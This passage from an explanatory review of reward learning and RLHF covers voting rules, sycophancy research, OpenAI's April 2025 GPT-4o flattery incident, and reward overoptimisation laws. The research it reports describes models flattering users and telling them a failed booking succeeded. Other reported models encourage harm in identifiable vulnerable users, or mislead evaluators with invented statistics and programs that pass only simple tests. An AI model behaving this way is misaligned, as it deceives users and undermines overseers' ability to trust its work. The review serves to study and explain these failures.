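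Developers can choose a voting rule deliberately instead of using a Borda count by accident. Nash learning has the better welfare guarantee, and Ge and colleagues designed a rule, based on counting head-to-head majority wins, that satisfies both of their axioms. But Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950 shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so developers have to decide which ones to give up. A new rule also cannot recover missing information. With only two answers and 80% of votes against mentioning the grant, Nash learning without a KL limit would always leave it out. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diversity can still discard acceptable alternatives if they end by selecting one winner.

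Separate scores or policies for different groups avoid some of these conflicts. In the coffee experiment, Brodkey and colleagues' method for overlapping groups cut distortion in the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. The method needs a list of groups in advance and each user's group membership during both training and use. The number of comparisons it needs is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population, so including a group that makes up 1% takes about a hundred times as many comparisons as learning for the population as a whole. If a group's members disagree, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before. *PAFO* (2026) found it necessary to fine-tune separate reward models on minority groups' data, because even a personalised reward model trained on everyone tends to learn the majority's preferences.

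Personal reward models depart furthest from a single score. If half of users want one answer and half want the other, a policy that treats everyone the same satisfies people half the time on average, while one that adapts to each user's type can satisfy them all. To limit the data needed from each person, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few shared reward functions and gives each rater a personal mixture of them. Users still give up some privacy, and a model tuned to someone's existing opinions may rarely challenge them. Personalisation also helps little when an answer affects other people, as with advice on how to treat a tenant or an employee. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* therefore assembles its personal reward models into a jury, so someone must again decide who sits on it and how to count the votes.

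## What happens when the people giving feedback are mistaken or easily pleased?

Better sampling and fairer voting rules help when raters disagree about values, but they don't correct errors that most raters share. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them or merely look right, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward agreement and the appearance of correctness. The simulated robot that put its hand between the camera and the object earned its reward by appearing to succeed. In language models, the most studied case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or good advice.

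### Do people choose agreeable answers?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first broad evidence of sycophancy in AI assistants. All five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

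To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A simple regression on these features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

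In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to see how the reward model behind Claude 2 scored persuasive answers that endorsed a misconception against answers that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the most difficult misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, although they had not voiced the misconceptions themselves. The test is severe because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts. Strong optimisation against a reward model would select for this kind of answer.

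Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too. Still, the reward model could have reduced sycophancy more, since using it to choose answers gave less sycophantic results when the researchers put an explicit request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation.

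Later work has narrowed the claim that people like being agreed with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. Their team at Meta had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The last column of the table covers only invalid claims about morals or relationships.

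| Source of comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, the answers were equally agreeable. For valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, the gap was about 14 points in both older datasets. In Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built from deliberately varied answers, people had almost no overall preference for agreement.

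These figures weaken the idea that raters simply reward flattery, but training on this data could still encourage it. A reward model trained on comparisons where agreement wins whenever the user is right may learn to reward agreement in general. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is also a direct incentive to endorse bad judgments. Arena voters are ordinary users who bring their own questions, whereas Anthropic's comparisons came from crowd workers who talked to the model as part of their job. Ordinary users may be more likely to believe the claims they make, and people who hold a misconception may well prefer an answer that repeats it. The datasets differ in too many other ways to test this explanation, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on them.

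### How training enlarges a small preference

A slight preference for agreement in the data can still produce a very sycophantic policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let g be 1 if an answer endorses the user's mistaken belief and 0 if it corrects it. Under weak optimisation pressure,

change in the average of g ≈ λ·Cov(g, U)

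where the covariance is taken over the reference model's answers to the prompt. (Their β is λ here, and they use λ for the weight of a penalty.) The result follows from the exponential formula. For small λ, the formula multiplies an answer's probability by about 1 + λ(U − average U), so answers gain or lose probability in proportion to how far their scores lie from the average. Adding up these changes for the endorsing answers gives λ times the covariance. If the reference model endorses the belief with probability p, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average score between endorsing and correcting answers.

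Suppose raters prefer an answer that endorses a mistaken belief over one that corrects it 62% of the time. Bradley-Terry fitting turns this into a score gap of about 0.5. If the reference model endorses the belief in 30% of its answers, the covariance between endorsement and score is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105. At λ = 0.1, endorsement therefore rises by about one percentage point, to 31%. This approximation breaks down at larger λ, but the exact figure is easy to compute if all endorsing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another. Endorsement then reaches 41% at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 10, even though raters chose the endorsing answer only 62% of the time.

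The factor p(1 − p) offers some protection, since weak training barely increases the share of answers that endorse a false belief if such answers are almost absent from the reference model's output. This protection fades as optimisation gets stronger, which can make even rare answers common, as in the earlier example of invented citations.

Average scores also become a poor guide at high pressure, because a few extreme scores can dominate. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while endorsing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred, perhaps an unusually eloquent one, which scores 5. Endorsing answers then average only 0.05. If they start as 30% of all answers, their share falls to 28% at λ = 1 but rises to 93% at λ = 2, where nearly all of them are the eloquent kind.

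Raters can usually prefer endorsing answers to corrections and still produce a reward model that gives endorsing answers a lower average score. This can happen because the average score gap equals the average log-odds of the raters' choices, and log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided defeats. For example, if 90% of endorsing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are offensive and win only 1% of the time, endorsing answers win 54% of comparisons overall but have a slightly lower average score than corrections.

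Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with the user over answering correctly. They used trivia and factual questions to which Sharma and colleagues had added a user's mistaken hint or an "Are you sure?" challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were correct, then scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar for reward models from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

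The team then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-n with a different language model. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell where it had favoured correction. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from. So the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change, and optimisation would reduce sycophancy on most of these prompts.

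The 30% to 40% figure is less secure. The agreeing answers came from a model instructed to support the user, and the correcting answers from a model instructed to be accurate, so they probably differed in tone as well as content. The researchers did not control for length or warmth. The reward models were also small. Fein and colleagues tested newer ones and found that all of them sometimes favoured a user's mistaken suggestion, which is better evidence that the problem persists.

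### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. For a given prompt, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing endorsement is

(1/λ)·log(M₁/M₀), or zero if this is negative

M₁ is the average of exp(λU) over the reference model's endorsing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the example with a constant score gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, and the policy endorses the belief in 30% of its answers however large λ is. The resulting policy is provably closer in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy than any other policy that adds no sycophancy. The penalty does not remove the reference model's own sycophancy.

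Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know that the user's belief is false. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge or a small classifier as the detector, but warn that answers can endorse a belief indirectly, such as through the facts they select. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

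They also see their results as support for feedback from AI judges that follow explicit rules, since such judges need not inherit the raters' bias. But the rules can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for desirable qualities without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 qualities likely to have this effect and trained a small Llama model twice for each, once with a rubric that emphasised the quality and once with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasising rubrics and 36.9% with the opposing ones. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10 and 1.7 at step 500, so it was still growing. The effect is modest even for hand-picked qualities,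 and with 20 random ones it went in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

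The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data, and the extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but in OpenAI's early assessment, each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal's check on sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. As with the goblins, OpenAI has not described training runs that each left out one signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

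Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI found that it sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a similar effect without training the models. When they placed a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

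Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and an A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the favourable results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was behaving badly. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

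The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users like being flattered, a flattering model does well in training and then passes the test. The expert testers were more useful because they checked the model's behaviour against a written standard and used their own judgment.

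In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, OpenAI added that it would test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

### Training on users' ratings

Ratings from users cost nothing and come from the people the product is meant to serve. But they are easier to exploit than hired raters' ratings, because a conversation contains clues about the person who will rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a policy can use those clues.

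Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The training method uses the ratings directly, without a separate reward model. They repeated the cycle of conversations, ratings and training until user satisfaction stopped rising. The starting model behaved well in nearly all the scenarios, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described an urge to use drugs or steal, and rated the model highly for encouraging them.

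Realistically, not every user would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. In a further experiment only 2% did, and the descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

This happens because optimisation reweights the answers to each prompt separately. If something in the prompt identifies a minority, that minority's ratings are not diluted by everyone else's. The vulnerable users came to harm because the chatbot could tell who they were, unlike the poorer students in the Pell Grant example, who lost out because it couldn't identify them.

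Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, and they found no difference from the original model when 2% of users were exploitable. The attempted remedies were also unreliable. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. When Williams and colleagues let the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified encouraging harm as good for the user.

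The researchers wrote the scenarios so that harmful answers would earn good ratings, which means the experiment can't be used to estimate how many real users would give such ratings. Data from Claude's users suggest that the incentive does exist. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. On a set of artificial prompts, a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes preferred the riskier answer.

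Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe type occurred less than once in a thousand. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives came back and said they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before the message was sent would not reflect that regret. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them, and they don't show how the same person would have rated a more independent-minded answer.

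*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined advice on conflicts between people. On the study's scales, sycophantic replies raised quality ratings by 0.38 points and people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.51. They also made people 1.08 points surer that they were in the right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the conflict. If good advice helps people make amends, a reward model trained on the quality ratings would reward worse advice, and more ratings of the same kind would make it do so more reliably.

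### Wrong answers that look right

People who want the truth can still reward falsehood if they can't check an answer in the time available. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this worse, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

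The team used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried one reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and another fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

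Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs judged correct (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
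| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed, but a developer relying on these evaluators would have seen a clear improvement. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing.

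The decline occurred because the outputs had become harder to judge, not because the evaluators made less effort. The readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were consistent and supported by invented statistics or selective quotation. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests, which the model had learned to make its programs pass. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and evaluators could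 easily find its mistake.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models using actual correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the models' remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. With more time, or tools for checking claims, the evaluators would probably have caught many of the errors. But more capable models might produce errors that take longer to find, and the results don't show which effect would be larger. The programming experiment used a hand-written reward, so only the two reading experiments give direct evidence about reward models.

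Wen and colleagues tried to identify the incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used this kind of probe to detect, almost perfectly, when a model deliberately trained to sabotage code was doing so. But when the programs came from a model given ordinary reward training, the probe was little better than guessing at which ones were wrong.

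## What happens to real quality as training against the score goes on?

Wen and colleagues could compare approval with correctness because their tasks had known answers. Most requests to a chatbot don't, so tracking real quality during training means asking people to judge outputs from many stages of the same run. Each stage needs many judgments because the changes are small. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these judgments by using a large reward model in place of people.

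### The gold reward model experiment

The stand-in, called the gold reward model, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, with either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. A gold model is usually much larger than its proxies because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

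As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and often fell. The table shows the answers that best-of-n, using a proxy with 12 million parameters, chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
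| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A description of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score jumps around for a single question, but its average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

This decline differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, points out that an overoptimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on prompts held back from training. A developer who watches only that score will therefore see steady progress.

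### Two laws for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is a natural scale because a small change to the policy shifts the average score in proportion to its size and KL in proportion to the square of its size. In the exponential formula for the ideal policy, if the scores have standard deviation σ, a small λ raises the average score by about λσ² and KL by about λ²σ²/2, so the gain in score is about σ√(2·KL). Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a roughly linear relationship between reward and √KL in its training runs.

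The gold score follows this line only at first. Two formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and proxy. Broadly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.

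The peak is where the slope is zero, which means α − 2βd = 0 for best-of-n and α − β − β log d = 0 for reinforcement learning. The table shows both peaks for made-up constants.

| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.25 | Reinforcement learning, α = 0.45, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) = 2 | exp(α/β − 1) = 7.4 |
| KL at the peak | 4 nats | 55 nats |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) = 1.00 | β·exp(α/β − 1) = 1.11 |
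| d at which the whole gain is lost | α/β = 4 | exp(α/β) = 20 |
| KL at that point | 16 nats | 403 nats |

With best-of-n, real quality peaks here at about 150 samples per answer. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples, whereas reinforcement learning can move further from the starting policy by running longer.

A slightly better proxy helps reinforcement learning much more than best-of-n in these formulas. If β falls by a tenth in both cases, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 to 4.9 nats and the gain rises from 1.00 to 1.11. For reinforcement learning, the peak moves from 55 to 106 nats and the gain rises from 1.11 to 1.39. A small error in estimating β would therefore badly misplace the predicted peak, so the formula is a risky guide to when to stop a particular run.

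The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the prediction held. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse, but it cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

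KL is also a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL in these experiments. Some of that KL is unrelated to the reward, since a policy can change its wording without changing either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score.

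### Larger proxies and larger policies

As the proxy reward models got larger, β fell smoothly while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed, so the peak came later in optimisation and was higher.

More comparisons helped too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whether their accuracy comes from size or from data.

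Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's flaws sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Two policy sizes are weak evidence, and later results are mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that were trained on medical questions. During training, a weak language model checked their answers against a list of criteria. A reference panel gave the larger policies higher scores. But the panel rejected some of the criteria that the weak checker newly credited during training, and the rejected share grew at a similar rate for all three sizes.

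*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that the effect of continued training on real quality depended on the reward model. The policies were trained to write stories, and the reward model was a 4-billion-parameter judge that picked the better of two. When the judge gave its verdict directly, larger policies did better. When it reasoned in writing first, real quality peaked around step 130 of about 460 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and near the end for smaller ones. These peaks are measured in training steps, not KL, so the largest policy may have exploited the judge more skilfully or may just have moved away from its starting point faster.

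### Stopping before the decline

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL, but not the gold score. The penalty made the policy settle closer to where it started, which had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

If a penalty acts like early stopping, a policy trained with one might never reach the decline in real quality. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They used policies and proxy reward models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and their gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. With a small KL penalty, the gold score rose and then flattened, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run, it peaked at step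 370 of 600 and then stayed level while the proxy score kept rising.

The researchers measured the share of the proxy gain that the gold score did not match:

1 − (gain in gold score)/(gain in proxy score)

In that run the share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Across the four pairings of policy and proxy, it ended between 41% and 66%. By this measure, about half of the apparent progress on the training curve was not real. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a penalty a fifth as strong, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties. The difference is small and comes from very few runs.

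Behaviour can also change greatly while average quality stays level. Two of the proxies were trained on the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate on held-out pairs (79.8%), but one was based on Qwen and the other on Llama. The researchers asked each trained policy about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% to 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama proxy invented far less, but they left most ordinary factual questions unanswered (67% for one policy and 98% for the other, up from 10% and 21% before training) and typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

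### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by researchers at MIT, proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The proof gives an upper bound:

gain ≤ σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward among possible answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

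The bound combines two limits. The first comes from the KL budget, and best-of-n illustrates it. Choosing the best of n answers uses about log n nats. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so K nats can give a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations. The proof shows that no other method can exceed this limit with the same KL budget, however good the reward model is.

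The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In the model, each answer's quality is independent of the others', so the comparisons carry no information about answers that weren't compared. At best, a policy can pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, whose quality is again the highest of a limited number of draws.

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is smaller, the comparisons contain unused information. If log M is smaller, moving further from the reference model brings no further benefit and can do harm when the proxy is flawed. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

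A simple procedure comes close to the bound by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers. This uses all M comparisons and, if the labels contain no errors, ranks the answers completely. Picking the best relevant answer from that ranking achieves at least about 70% of the maximum when both the data and the budget are large.

When data is the limit, this law means that further gains require far more of it. Doubling √(log M) means quadrupling log M, which means raising M to the fourth power. A developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the gain by only 9%.

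To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model from the Nemotron series and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and had the gold model label up to 300,000 pairs. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. When they plotted these peaks against √(log M) for training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a straight line explained 97% to 99% of the variation. When they added random errors, so that about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, a straight line explained 95% to 96%.

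The fit is stronger evidence that the gain grows very slowly than that it follows the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as the square root of log M (99.0% against 99.2%), and the difference was not statistically significant. If the gain were proportional to log M, doubling it would require squaring M rather than raising it to the fourth power. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better on error-free labels. The fourth power follows from the theoretical law rather than the fitted lines, because those lines also have an intercept.

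The proof does not fully explain the fit either. The test prompts were new, so the comparisons had not covered their answers, and any gain had to come from the proxy generalising. For instance, it might learn that people dislike invented citations and apply this to new answers. In the theory, p stands in for all such generalisation. Still, other measurements also show slowly diminishing returns. In Wang and colleagues' measurements at best-of-64, the unmatched share of the proxy gain fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Stiennon and colleagues, who used human labels, found that each doubling of the comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

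The theory assumes that someone chooses the comparisons before knowing anything about the answers' quality. Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves might do better. Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate by how much. If a developer divides a run that covers distance d into k equal stages and fits a new proxy at each one, the final gain increases by

βd log k

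With the constants in the earlier example, four stages would add 1.5 standard deviations to the 1.1 from a single stage. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested. It must also fail for large k, since the law breaks down over very short distances.

### What a gold model cannot show

All these results depend on treating one reward model as the truth, which leaves out the problems of the last two sections. A single gold model doesn't represent conflicting interests, such as those of the students who did and did not need the Pell Grant. Its scores are also correct by definition, so if it scores flattery highly, a policy that learns to flatter counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, because it measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not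 between the labels and what people really want.

In the riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole answer higher than the correct answer, "A sponge". By gold score, the choice from 30,000 samples was the best in the table.

A gold model may also be unreliable on heavily optimised outputs, as a proxy is. In the story-writing experiments, the gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but this is little evidence of how well it judges stories optimised to score well with a related model. In one setting, when the policy's gold rating was at its highest, 94% of its outputs began with the same line, and readers might well have tired of them.

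The same study found that judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on fixed pairs, but that training against direct judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. The gold judge was also a direct judge from the same model family, so it may have shared the direct judges' biases. When the researchers had a different model compare policies from the two kinds of judge, the policy trained with a direct judge won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show which kind is better. To reduce the risk of shared bias, Wang and colleagues checked their gold reward against judges from an unrelated model family, which agreed with it on about 86% of pairs. But those judges were also language models and could make the same mistakes.

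### Experiments with human judges

Few teams have used human evaluators to track overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to give feedback during training, and that nearly all earlier studies therefore used synthetic set-ups.

Stiennon and colleagues did use people to judge quality in the summarisation experiment mentioned earlier. They trained policies against an early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and the reward model's scores eventually ran opposite to labellers' preferences. A better reward model would probably have allowed more optimisation before the summaries got worse.

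In a 2022 study, Anthropic split its human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained policies against the first model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. Larger reward models were more robust, as in the gold model experiments. Because the two models may share mistakes, agreement between them does not prove that quality is improving. The study also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy from different stages of training. They found large improvements, but these did not match the reward model's predictions.

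Crowdworkers also compared two policies whose reward models had each learned from about 44,000 comparisons. The first reward model learned only from comparisons of older outputs. For the second, two thirds of the comparisons involved better outputs, including some from policies already trained with RLHF. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports collecting fresh comparisons in stages, although it does not test the βd log k formula.

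Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison between human and artificial labels in *AlpacaFarm*. They collected 10,000 human comparisons of answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, fitted a reward model, and optimised against it with PPO, best-of-n and fine-tuning on the best samples. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting answers with those from an older OpenAI model. As the learned reward rose, the win rate in the crowdworkers' comparisons improved and then fell.

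The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4 providing both the training labels and the final judgments. The decline disappeared, even though GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). In this simulation, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, whereas human judges gave best-of-1,024 a win rate of 51% and PPO 55%. A developer relying on the simulation would have concluded that it was safe to optimise for much longer.

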